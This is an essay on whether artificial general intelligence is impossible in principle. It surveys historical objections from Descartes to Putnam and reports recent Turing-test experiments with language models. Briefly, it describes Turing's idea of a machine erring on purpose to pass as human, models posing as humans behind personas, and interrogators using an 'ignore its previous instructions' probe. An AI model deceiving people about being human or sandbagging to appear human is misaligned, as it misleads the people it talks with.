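# Is artificial general intelligence impossible in principle? The arguments, the analogies and the replies

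## What "impossible in principle" means, and what the table and the watermelon are meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers disagree about whether anyone could build one, and the dispute is older than the electronic computer. Some hold that AGI is impossible in principle, meaning that logic, the meaning of the words, mathematics or physical law rules it out, regardless of effort or resources. Others take the engineering view that AGI is possible and that research can solve the problems standing in the way.

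Both sides still have defenders. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems its builders would have to model. In 2007, two AGI researchers, Pennachin and Goertzel, called AGI "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one. Rapaport contrasts their remark with the impossibility claim in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024).

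An anonymous analogy for the impossibility view compares improving computers until they are intelligent to improving a table until it grows into a watermelon. Few people would dispute that a table can't become a watermelon. What this implies about computers depends on why it can't, and there are several possible reasons.

### What the machine would have to do

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that definition and object that the term has no precise meaning. Definitions do vary, and the differences matter when judging whether AGI has arrived. An argument that AGI is impossible can use a rougher definition, because it is supposed to apply to every machine that would come close to being AGI.

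Rapaport's contrast with "narrow" AI gives a rough idea of what AGI means. A chess program that cannot see or solve algebra problems is narrow, whereas an AGI would be a single system that does most or all such tasks in a coordinated way. Human abilities cover a range, and Rapaport, following a colleague, points out that an AGI only has to fall within that range, so it would not have to match any particular person.

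Without the words "or to learn to do", the definition would require an AGI to perform every human task straight away. The impossibility argument would then be very short, but it would also rule out human intelligence, because no human can do that. The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* recommends defining AGI by the capacity to learn such tasks and gives the example of Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia. An AGI need not already know Karakalpak, but on meeting it for the first time, it should be able to analyse the sounds and grammar, make educated guesses about the syntax and learn to converse, as a human linguist would.

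Consciousness is not part of this definition. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes AGI, which depends on how many things a system can do, from "strong AI", which would have genuine thoughts, feelings and experiences. So an argument that machines cannot feel anything shows that AGI is impossible only with the further premise that some human intellectual task requires feeling. Some critics reject capability as the test altogether. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* objects to the assumption that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. That objection may well be right about thought in some richer sense, but a machine could still do everything the capability definition requires.

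### Six kinds of "cannot"

The word "impossible" covers very different claims. *Varieties of Modality* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten sentences containing "cannot", each true on some reading but for quite different reasons. The same person can accept such a sentence in one sense and reject it in another. For example, Caesar could have left the palace in the sense that the doors were unlocked, but could not have left in the sense that he had promised to stay. Six senses matter for AGI, and they can be roughly ordered from strictest to weakest.

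Conceptual impossibility is at the top. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". Research can't overcome this kind of barrier, and anyone who avoids it by redefining the word is talking about something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* counts something as physically possible if it is logically consistent with the laws of physics. A train travelling at 150 miles an hour is therefore physically possible, but faster-than-light travel and a perpetual motion machine are not. Landgrebe and Smith, whose book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* is the target of Rapaport's paper, put AGI in the same category as the perpetual motion machine. Rapaport replies that established laws exclude perpetual motion, while the barrier Landgrebe and Smith describe is closer to extreme difficulty.

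The third kind, uncomputability, rests on an exact account of what a computer is, which Alan Turing gave in 1936. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, describes his machines as simple abstract devices for investigating the extent and limits of what can be computed. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine, by a fixed table of rules, whether the machine stops or which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. Turing also showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can carry out the steps of any other when a description of that machine is written on its tape. Almost every modern computer is in essence a universal machine with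 a finite memory, which is why the same laptop can play chess and do accounts.

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a fixed procedure as a finite set of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so. Logicians accept the thesis mainly because a Turing machine can carry out every procedure of this kind that anyone has examined, and because several very different definitions of "calculable" turned out to cover the same class of functions.

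People often take the Church-Turing thesis to cover more than it does. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects examples, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's statement that Turing had proved his universal machine could compute whatever any computer of any design can. Turing proved that it can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can. The thesis adds a claim about people who work by rote. It doesn't cover brains, or the insight and ingenuity that its definition sets aside and an AGI would presumably need. Supporters of the engineering view therefore can't rely on Church and Turing alone. If the machine is to be an ordinary computer, they also need the premise that a program can produce what human intelligence produces. Anyone who argues from uncomputability that AGI is impossible needs that premise to be false.

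There are some functions that no program can compute. One example is a tool that inspects any program and reports, always correctly, whether it will finish or hang forever. Suppose somebody had written such a tool, H. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H reports "finishes" and stops if H reports "hangs". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports, so H is wrong either way and no such tool can exist. Rapaport treats this proof as the standard that a mathematical impossibility claim has to meet, but also notes its limit, since many individual programs are easy to judge.

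The theorem covers Turing machines, and extending it to every conceivable device takes some physics. On paper, a machine that performs each step in half the time of the step before could settle the question for any program, because

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2,$$

so infinitely many steps would fit into two units of time. Nobody knows how to build one. The example does show that "no Turing machine can do it" and "nothing can do it" are separate claims.

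A problem can be computable and still intractable, which means that some program can solve it but none can do so in a feasible time. For example, a lock might have a row of on–off switches, open for exactly one setting and give no hint until then. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a device that tries a billion per second opens the lock within about a thousandth of a second. With 100 switches there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and the same device could need some forty trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

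Unlearnability is different again. Many banks give customers a small device that shows a fresh six-digit code for each login. The bank's computer works out the same code in an instant from a secret key, so a short, fast program for producing the codes plainly exists. A thief who has written down ten thousand old codes still cannot work out the next one, as long as the cryptography is sound. No feasible amount of data and computing leads from the codes to the program. (The thief could of course steal the key. What is unlearnable from one kind of evidence may be easy to get some other way.)

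The weakest sense of "impossible" is impractical. Travelling from London to New York in less than an hour is impossible in this sense because nobody has built a passenger plane that fast, but such a plane would break no law of nature.

The first three rungs count as impossibility in principle, and the last does not. Intractability and unlearnability fall somewhere in between. Someone with unlimited time could open the lock by trying every setting, so opening it is logically possible, but nobody has unlimited time. Both also tend to rule out one method but not others. For example, a locksmith may pick the lock without trying any settings.

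Arguments in this area tend to start with one sense of "impossible" and end with another. Rapaport distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot", the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems such as the brain, from a "Logical Cannot", the claim that no mathematics ever could. Rapaport's main complaint against Landgrebe and Smith is that their book asserts the second but offers evidence for the first.

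### The comparison as an argument

Written out in steps, the comparison looks something like this:

1. A table and a watermelon are different kinds of thing.
2. Improving a thing of one kind yields only a better thing of that kind.
3. So nobody can turn a table into a watermelon by improving it.
4. Computers differ from intelligent things as tables differ from watermelons.
5. So nobody can make a computer intelligent by improving it.

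Premise 2 is false as a general rule, since a wagon-maker who adds an engine and a steering wheel has made a car. To keep the argument, its defender has to restrict premise 2 to kinds that differ in some special way, say what that difference is, and show that it also separates computers from intelligence. Premise 4 is that last claim, stated without support. The image doesn't help with any of this, because it is a case where everyone already accepts the conclusion. Rival images are also easy to find. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly". Improving a kite never produces a bird either, but people still built aeroplanes.

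The gulf might be that the sentence "this computer is intelligent" makes no sense, that computers are made of the wrong stuff, or that engineers are doing the wrong sort of work on them.

If the objection is that calling a machine intelligent makes no sense, the missing premise is that "intelligent" cannot apply to a machine, whatever the machine does, just as "blue" cannot apply to the number two. Philosophers call sentences like "The number two is blue" category mistakes, a term Gilbert Ryle coined, but they disagree about what is wrong with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the most popular view has been that they are meaningless, while a minority that includes Quine has held that they have a truth value like other sentences. The entry also shows that the oddness can depend on the audience. "The priest is pregnant" sounds wrong only to people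 who assume that all priests are men. "The machine is thinking" could sound odd in the same way, because of what listeners have so far believed about machines.

The table is a poor example of a category mistake. "The table grew into a watermelon" would make sense in a fairy tale, and people reject it because they understand it and know that tables don't do that. If AGI is defined by capability, the premise that machine intelligence is a category mistake is also hard to defend, because a claim like "This machine learned Karakalpak in a week" is ordinary and can be checked. Someone who accepts that the claim might be true but still won't call the machine intelligent is making a point about the word, and hasn't shown any limit on what the machine can do.

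If the objection is about material, it needs the premise that only certain materials, such as living tissue, can be intelligent. Some kinds of thing do depend on what they are made of. *Varieties of Modality* gives the example of gold. On a widely held view, a substance that lacks atomic number 79 is not gold, however closely it resembles gold, and it took chemistry to find that out. The claim that intelligence requires biology could also be a necessary truth that the meaning of the word doesn't reveal, but it would need evidence, as the claim about gold did. Defining AGI by its capabilities also makes it much less like gold and more like a bridge, which can be stone, steel or rope as long as it carries people across.

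*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) comes fairly close to this reading. It argues that organisms and algorithms have radically different architectures, and predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. This prediction leaves AGI possible, since people would still have made it. The paper also relies on a difference in how organisms and algorithms are organised, which is not quite the same as a difference in what they are made of.

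On the last reading, the problem is the method. The missing premise is that making computers faster, or training them on more data, cannot produce intelligence, just as sanding and varnishing cannot produce fruit. This may be the most natural reading, given the word "grow", but it supports the weakest conclusion. Someone can be quite sure that present methods will fail and still expect another to succeed. To show that intelligence is impossible in principle, the premise would have to cover every method that anyone could ever use, and one example of a hopeless method is far from enough to establish that.

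### Fifty watermelons from one table

The readings come apart when one asks what it would really take to get watermelons out of a table. Take a wooden table of 20 kg. About 2 kg of that is moisture, and carbon makes up roughly half of the remaining 18 kg, so the table holds about 9 kg of carbon. Burn it completely, and the carbon leaves as carbon dioxide, some 33 kg of gas. Plants build their tissue from carbon dioxide. A watermelon of 5 kg is more than nine-tenths water and contains about 0.43 kg of dry matter, of which a little over two-fifths is carbon, or about 0.18 kg. Then

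$$\frac{9\ \text{kg}}{0.18\ \text{kg}} = 50,$$

so the carbon in one table would suffice for some fifty watermelons. The sum counts the fruit alone. The vines and roots need carbon too, the water and minerals have to come from somewhere else, and in the open air most of the gas would drift away, so a gardener who wanted to try this would need a sealed greenhouse and would harvest fewer than fifty.

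So neither the table's matter nor physical law prevents it from becoming a watermelon. But however long a carpenter works on the table, the work may improve it without bringing it any closer to being a watermelon. The claim that "a table cannot become a watermelon" is therefore true only if we limit the allowed operations to carpentry and rule out burning the table and using its matter to grow a watermelon.

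In one sense, the sentence stays true whatever operations are allowed. *Varieties of Modality* mentions the view that a wooden desk is essentially wooden, so a desk made of another material, however similar, would be a different desk. By the same reasoning, the watermelon in the greenhouse is not the table that was burned. This point about identity doesn't undermine the engineering view, because people who want an AGI don't care whether the finished machine still counts as the same object as the computer it started from, or as a computer at all.

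A better defence of the comparison is that the gardener needed a seed. The table supplied carbon, but the organisation that turned it into fruit came from a living plant with a very long ancestry. Perhaps silicon will likewise lack intelligence until something already alive passes it on. The carbon calculation cannot refute this, because it concerns only wood and fruit. But this defence shifts the question from material to process. The table lacked a process that arranges matter in the right way, so for computers one would have to ask whether any program, or any way of training one, can do the corresponding job. A universal machine at least differs from a table in this respect, since a new program changes what it does without changing its material. The comparison provides no evidence about whether such a machine can do everything that human intelligence can do.

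## 1637 to 1950: early objections to thinking machines and Turing's answers

In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), three centuries before Turing described his universal machine, René Descartes argued that no machine could do everything that people do. He believed that animals are machines, and that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one. But he thought a mechanical human would fail two tests.

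Descartes's first test was whether a machine could hold a conversation. He allowed that it could utter words, and even suitable ones, such as a cry of pain when someone touches it in a certain spot. But he thought it could not arrange words in new ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people say to it, which even the dullest people can do. His second test was whether a machine could act well across a wide range of tasks. It might do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps time better, but it would fail at others and so reveal that it did not act from understanding. Descartes explained both failures in the same way. He held that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could hold enough arrangements to act in all the situations of life as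 people do by using reason.

This is already an argument against generality. Descartes conceded what people now call narrow AI and denied AGI, and his premise would fill the gap in the comparison with the table: a machine is a bundle of special-purpose parts, and adding more of them never produces a general ability. His conclusion was milder than it may look. He called such a machine "morally impossible", which at the time meant too improbable for anyone to reckon with, and fell short of a contradiction. (He also held that the rational soul cannot arise from matter at all. That would be an impossibility in principle, but the two tests were meant to support it, so it can't be used to support them.)

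About machines that really do need a separate arrangement for each case, Descartes was right. Suppose a machine stores one prepared answer for every possible message of 300 characters, using 26 letters and a space. The number of messages is

$$27^{300} \approx 10^{429},$$

and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those messages are gibberish, but if just one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10¹²⁹ answers to store.

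Turing's work of 1936 removed the premise that a machine needs a different arrangement of parts for each kind of action. According to Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), Turing studied how people calculate and then showed how a machine could do it in the same way. A clerk can move from addition to division by following different rules with the same hand, and the rules for addition cover endless sums that nobody has ever written down. The same holds for a universal machine, so a fixed set of parts can produce an unlimited variety of actions, which Descartes thought only reason could do.

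Somebody still has to supply the machine's instructions, so a follower of Descartes can defend a weaker version of the premise, that a machine needs a separate program for each kind of task. Nothing Turing proved in 1936 shows that a single program could do every kind of task that humans can.

### Leibniz's mill and Lovelace's engine

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who had designed a calculating machine, raised a different objection in the *Monadology* (1714). He imagined a machine whose structure made it think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz inferred that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

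The inference is shaky. Someone walking through a giant chess computer would see switches opening and closing but nothing that looked like a threat to the queen, though the computer may well be threatening it. A property of the whole arrangement needn't be visible in any one part. Felt experience might be an exception, and many philosophers think the argument still has some force there. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells exchanging chemicals, so the argument gives no reason to treat machines and brains differently. It also sets no limit on what a machine can do, since Leibniz never supposes that the mill performs badly.

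In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes her as writing that the engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned this into a general argument that no programmed machine is intelligent, because a machine does only what its programmers know how to order, while intelligence sometimes produces what nobody knew how to order. If sound, this argument would apply to every computer, however powerful, whereas Lovelace's remark was only about the Analytical Engine.

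### The imitation game

Turing opened the 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it. Answering it from the way people normally use "machine" and "think" would amount to an opinion poll, which he called absurd. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, suggests Turing also had an unstated reason: until about 1950, "machines can think" sounded like a contradiction in terms, so ordinary usage would have ruled out thinking machines before anyone built one.

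Turing's replacement question is based on a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, he has a man play the woman's part. In the version now known as the Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

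The players' answers are typed, so the interrogator cannot judge them by looks or voice, and the questions can be on almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The game therefore combines Descartes's conversation test with much of his test of range. Turing was asking about "imaginable computers", not those in use in 1950. Because digital computers are universal, he could narrow the question to whether one particular computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play the game well.

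Failing the imitation game proves little about whether a machine can think, because a machine might think in a way so unlike a person that it gives itself away at once. In the same way, slow arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that we needn't worry about it if a machine does play well.

It is uncertain how seriously Turing meant his answers as philosophy. The introduction to a reprint, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, quotes his friend Robin Gandy, a fellow logician, who thought Turing intended the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda". Gandy remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

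### Turing's replies

Turing listed nine objections. He thought that people who objected only because they dreaded thinking machines needed consolation more than refutation. He took telepathy seriously enough to propose a "telepathy-proof room". He also answered an objection from Gödel's theorem that later philosophers developed much further. The other six deal with souls, feelings, particular abilities, originality, the brain and rules.

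According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to humans but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant with a suitably improved brain, and could do the same for a machine, whose builders would be providing a home for a soul much as parents do. If God is omnipotent, this is a good answer to the claim that a thinking machine is *impossible*, though it doesn't answer someone who thinks God could give a machine a soul but never will.

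The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if we can know a machine thinks only by being that machine, the same is true of other people, and each of us can be certain only of our own mind. Most people would rather follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing argued that if behaviour is good enough evidence that people think, it should also be good enough for a machine that can defend its sonnet under questioning. He imagined such a machine explaining that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day", and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

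Turing's reply is too quick as an argument about consciousness, because people rely on more than behaviour when they credit each other with feelings. Other people also have similar bodies and histories, so someone can doubt that a machine feels anything without doubting that their neighbour does. The reply works better as a defence of machine capability, because Jefferson's demand concerns the thoughts and feelings behind a sonnet, not whether a machine could write one. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering whether machines can think.

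Many critics accept everything machines have achieved so far but name something they say no machine will ever do. Turing's list of examples includes being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and using words properly. He suspected that the critics were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for narrow purposes and short of storage. His explanation has held up well, and it also fits Descartes, who knew machines such as clocks and fountains. It doesn't prove that machines can do anything on the list, and each item has to be settled separately.

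One of the listed disabilities is that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could identify them with arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine built for the game would make errors on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the respondent pauses for thirty seconds when asked to add 34957 and 70764, then answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

Another objection is Descartes's complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour, which Turing considered just a way of saying that they lack storage. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits and so had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, possible states. That answers any worry about the number of arrangements, but a store full of random digits has just as many states and no skill, so a machine's skill depends on its program.

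Turing gave several answers to Lovelace, of uneven quality. Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he pointed out that she was describing the evidence of her time and had not ruled out thinking in later machines. He also reported that machines often surprised him. By itself this shows little, because dice surprise people too. But he traced the objection to the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone can know all the rules of chess and have no idea of the best move. In the same way, a programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will produce. "It does only what we order" is true if it means that the machine follows its instructions, but the argument from Lovelace's remark needs it to mean that the programmer already had the result, which is false.

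His best answer is the learning machine. Turing estimated that a program for the game might need about 10⁹ binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might just manage it:

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9}.$$

As a quicker method, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, as evolution does but with more foresight. He would teach it partly through rewards and punishments, but more through instructions in a symbolic language. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, so it would no longer be doing only what somebody knew how to order it to do. Language models fit this description fairly well, since their engineers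 write the training procedure and not the replies.

The proposal also answers the surviving version of Descartes's premise, that a machine needs a separate program for each task, because one program that learns could replace them. A critic may object that whatever the machine learns still comes from people. Turing replied that people can't be sure their own original work didn't simply grow out of what they were taught.

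Another objection is that a digital computer, which moves in separate steps, can't imitate the nervous system, which is continuous, so that a small error in measuring one impulse may make a large difference later. Turing compared the brain to a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine that gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will print when someone asks for π, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two apart. Continuity alone is therefore no obstacle, because the game requires a plausible human answer rather than the answer a particular brain would have given. Turing's reply assumes that somebody can find suitable probabilities, which is easy for π but far harder for a conversation.

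The argument from informality is that people are not machines, because machines run on rules and no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing accepted the premise about rules but rejected the inference, which has the same flaw as arguing that a cat is not an animal because all dogs are animals and a cat is not a dog. The argument becomes valid if "rules" means laws of nature governing the body instead of precepts that a person consults, but nobody knows that there are no such laws, and failing to find them is weak evidence. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would answer next. His rebuttal succeeds, but programmers still can't type in rules that nobody can state, which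 is another reason why Turing needed machines that learn.

In all of these replies, Turing was defending his view against objections. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and said the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

### The forecast and the experiments

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent figure is part of Turing's forecast, not the criterion for passing. To pass, a machine must make the interrogator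 err as often as in the game between a man and a woman.

No such program had appeared by the end of 2000. One of the models that later succeeded, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, roughly 6,500 times Turing's figure but within the range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ that he gave for the storage of a human brain.

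Early tests of language models used an easier game with a single witness, which left the interrogator nobody to compare the machine with. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave participants five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

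The same researchers first reported experiments with the three-party game in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Some models received only background information and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A further study of 396 fifteen-minute games used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The figures show how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

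| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

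Turing's forecast corresponds to 30% in this table, and every model with a persona scored well above that. ELIZA, which mostly rearranges the user's own words, came within three points of 30% among the online workers, so that threshold is easy to approach. Jones and Bergen used 50%, the rate at which interrogators would err if they were guessing, and the models with personas met that standard too. GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against. This can happen because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines talk, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a person does.

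The interrogators were fairly undemanding, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. A witness's ignorance was a good sign that it was human, which supports Turing's guess that a machine would have to hide its strengths.

The transcripts also contained clues that people missed. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, used 557 pairs of these conversations to test whether software could identify which one in each pair was with the human. The commercial detector GPTZero was right 89% of the time and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 about 78%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. So the machines were indistinguishable from humans to ordinary people in a short chat, but not in every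 respect. GPTZero did much worse on ELIZA, at 59%, which suggests that it detects statistical patterns typical of language models rather than the absence of thought. In spoken conversation, even human listeners could often tell the difference. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that they judged real speakers of English to be human 87% of the time and the best speech system 38%. Turing, however, deliberately kept voices out of his game.

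### What passing shows

According to Rapaport, whether a machine passes the Turing test depends on the judge's response as much as on the machine, just as the winner of a cooking contest depends partly on who is tasting. He describes a user who pretended to be Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA. The program happened to repeat an earlier remark at an apt moment, which prompted a new insight of the user's own about the play.

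Rapaport therefore separates "credulous" judges, who chat and take the answers at face value, from "incredulous" ones, who probe like an expert examiner. In January 2026 he held that language models had passed with credulous judges but generally not with incredulous ones. He lists eighteen things an incredulous judge should look for, including making and carrying out plans, acting without a prompt, remembering earlier conversations and caring about truth. He offers these as research goals, not as limits on machines, and concedes that models may already do some of what he says they cannot. He also thinks Turing meant the game to show how people would come to treat a machine that seemed intelligent, not what intelligence really is.

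When a machine passes Turing's test, the result counts against Descartes even if the interrogators were credulous. He predicted that no machine could reply to the sense of whatever people say to it as well as the dullest person can, and machines now do this well enough that interrogators pick them as the human over real people. The result does not settle his test of range, which is closer to AGI. An interrogator could apply that test by spending a day teaching both witnesses some Karakalpak and a new board game. A five-minute chat is too short for this, but Turing's question about imaginable computers would allow it.

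## From 1949: whether calling a machine intelligent is a category mistake

Turing thought the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" could not settle whether machines can think. Many philosophers of his time blamed misused words for a good share of philosophical problems, and some concluded that "this machine thinks" is a misuse. If they were right, a machine can't be intelligent, just as the number two can't be blue, and no experiment is needed to show it.

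The term "category mistake" comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In the first chapter, *Descartes' Myth*, a foreigner visiting Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, then asks where the University is. He expects one more building, and his hosts explain that the University is just the way everything he has already seen is organised. Someone who bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove would make the same mistake by claiming to have bought a pair of gloves as well.

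Ryle attacked what he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", a doctrine he traced mainly to Descartes. It holds that each person has a body that is in space and obeys mechanical laws, and a mind that is not in space and that only its owner can observe. Descartes had noticed that words like "witty" and "careful" don't describe mechanical processes. Ryle thought Descartes was wrong to infer that they must describe hidden, non-mechanical processes. He argued that they describe how people do things that everyone can see. Ryle accepted that mental processes occur, and gave long division and making a joke as examples. But he thought materialists were also answering an improper question. He compared asking whether the world contains minds or only bodies to asking whether someone bought two gloves or a pair.

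Ryle charged people who believe in a separate mind with a category mistake, so his argument is awkward to use against the idea that machines can be intelligent. On his view, Leibniz's visitor, who walks through the mill and finds no perception among its parts, makes the same mistake as the foreigner in Oxford. So does a critic who grants that a machine converses, plans and corrects itself but still asks where its intelligence is.

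Ryle did not, however, think that performing well was enough for intelligence. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but people call neither of them intelligent. To be intelligent, he wrote, is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". On his account, an intelligent performer is ready to detect and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to learn from the example of others. A clock does none of this, but a program that tests its own code, finds a fault and repairs it does at least some of it, and Ryle's description does not mention a biological body. A critic can reply that only a person really applies a standard, but then has to explain what applying it involves beyond these abilities, without appealing to the non-physical mind that Ryle rejected.

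### What we say of human beings and of what resembles them

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is more useful to the critics. In §281 he says that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. In §360 he considers the protest that a machine surely cannot think. He denies that this is an empirical statement and says that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks.

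On this view, the protest that machines don't think expresses a rule for using the word "think", not a discovery like the finding that iron rusts. If that rule excluded machines, a thinking machine would be impossible in the strictest sense. But the rule also covers "what is like" a human being, and Wittgenstein doesn't specify how alike the two must be, or in which respects. In §281 he counts behaviour as relevant. In §359 he asks whether we should call the human body a machine, and answers that it comes as close as possible to being one. A machine that behaved enough like a person would therefore fall under the rule as it stands.

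The rule also describes how people use words, and usage changes, as Turing expected it to in this case. Chatbots now display the word "thinking" while they prepare an answer, and users repeat it without embarrassment. That is weak evidence that the machines think, since people used to say the same of slow desktop computers. But the critics' argument rests on how people talk, and usage supports it less clearly now than it did in 1953.

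### Ziff's robots

In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), the American philosopher Paul Ziff tried to draw a firmer line. He imagined robots that look and act like people, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Only a living creature can literally have feelings.
2. A robot is a mechanism, and a mechanism is not a living creature. (There could be a broken-down robot, Ziff wrote, but not a dead one.)
3. So no robot can literally have feelings, whatever it does.

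Both premises are supposed to follow from the meanings of the words. Okamoto (2018) points out in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate* that the argument doesn't depend on any particular technology. If it works against the machines of 1959, it works equally well against those of 2026. Ziff also argued that because a robot is programmed, its makers could have it act tired after lifting a feather and fresh after lifting a ton, and that it could no more mean what it said than a phonograph record could.

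The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart replied a few months later in *Professor Ziff on robots*. He attacked the contrast between artefacts and living things, arguing that if the Book of Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts and would still have feelings. He also considered machines that copy themselves with small random changes and so evolve over many generations. He thought it hard to say in what sense their descendants would not be alive.

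Smart's examples weaken the second premise, but Ziff can reply that Adam was never a mechanism because he was made of flesh, and that the evolved machines would still be made of metal. The argument then rests on what something is made of or how it is built inside, and Hilary Putnam took up this version.

### Putnam's Oscar

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, supposed that people had built robots with the same psychology as humans. The robots would behave like humans, and the simplest and most revealing explanation of their behaviour would also use the same states as ours, such as beliefs, preferences and sensations, related to one another in the same ways. Only the physical parts would differ. Putnam asked whether one of these robots, Oscar, is conscious.

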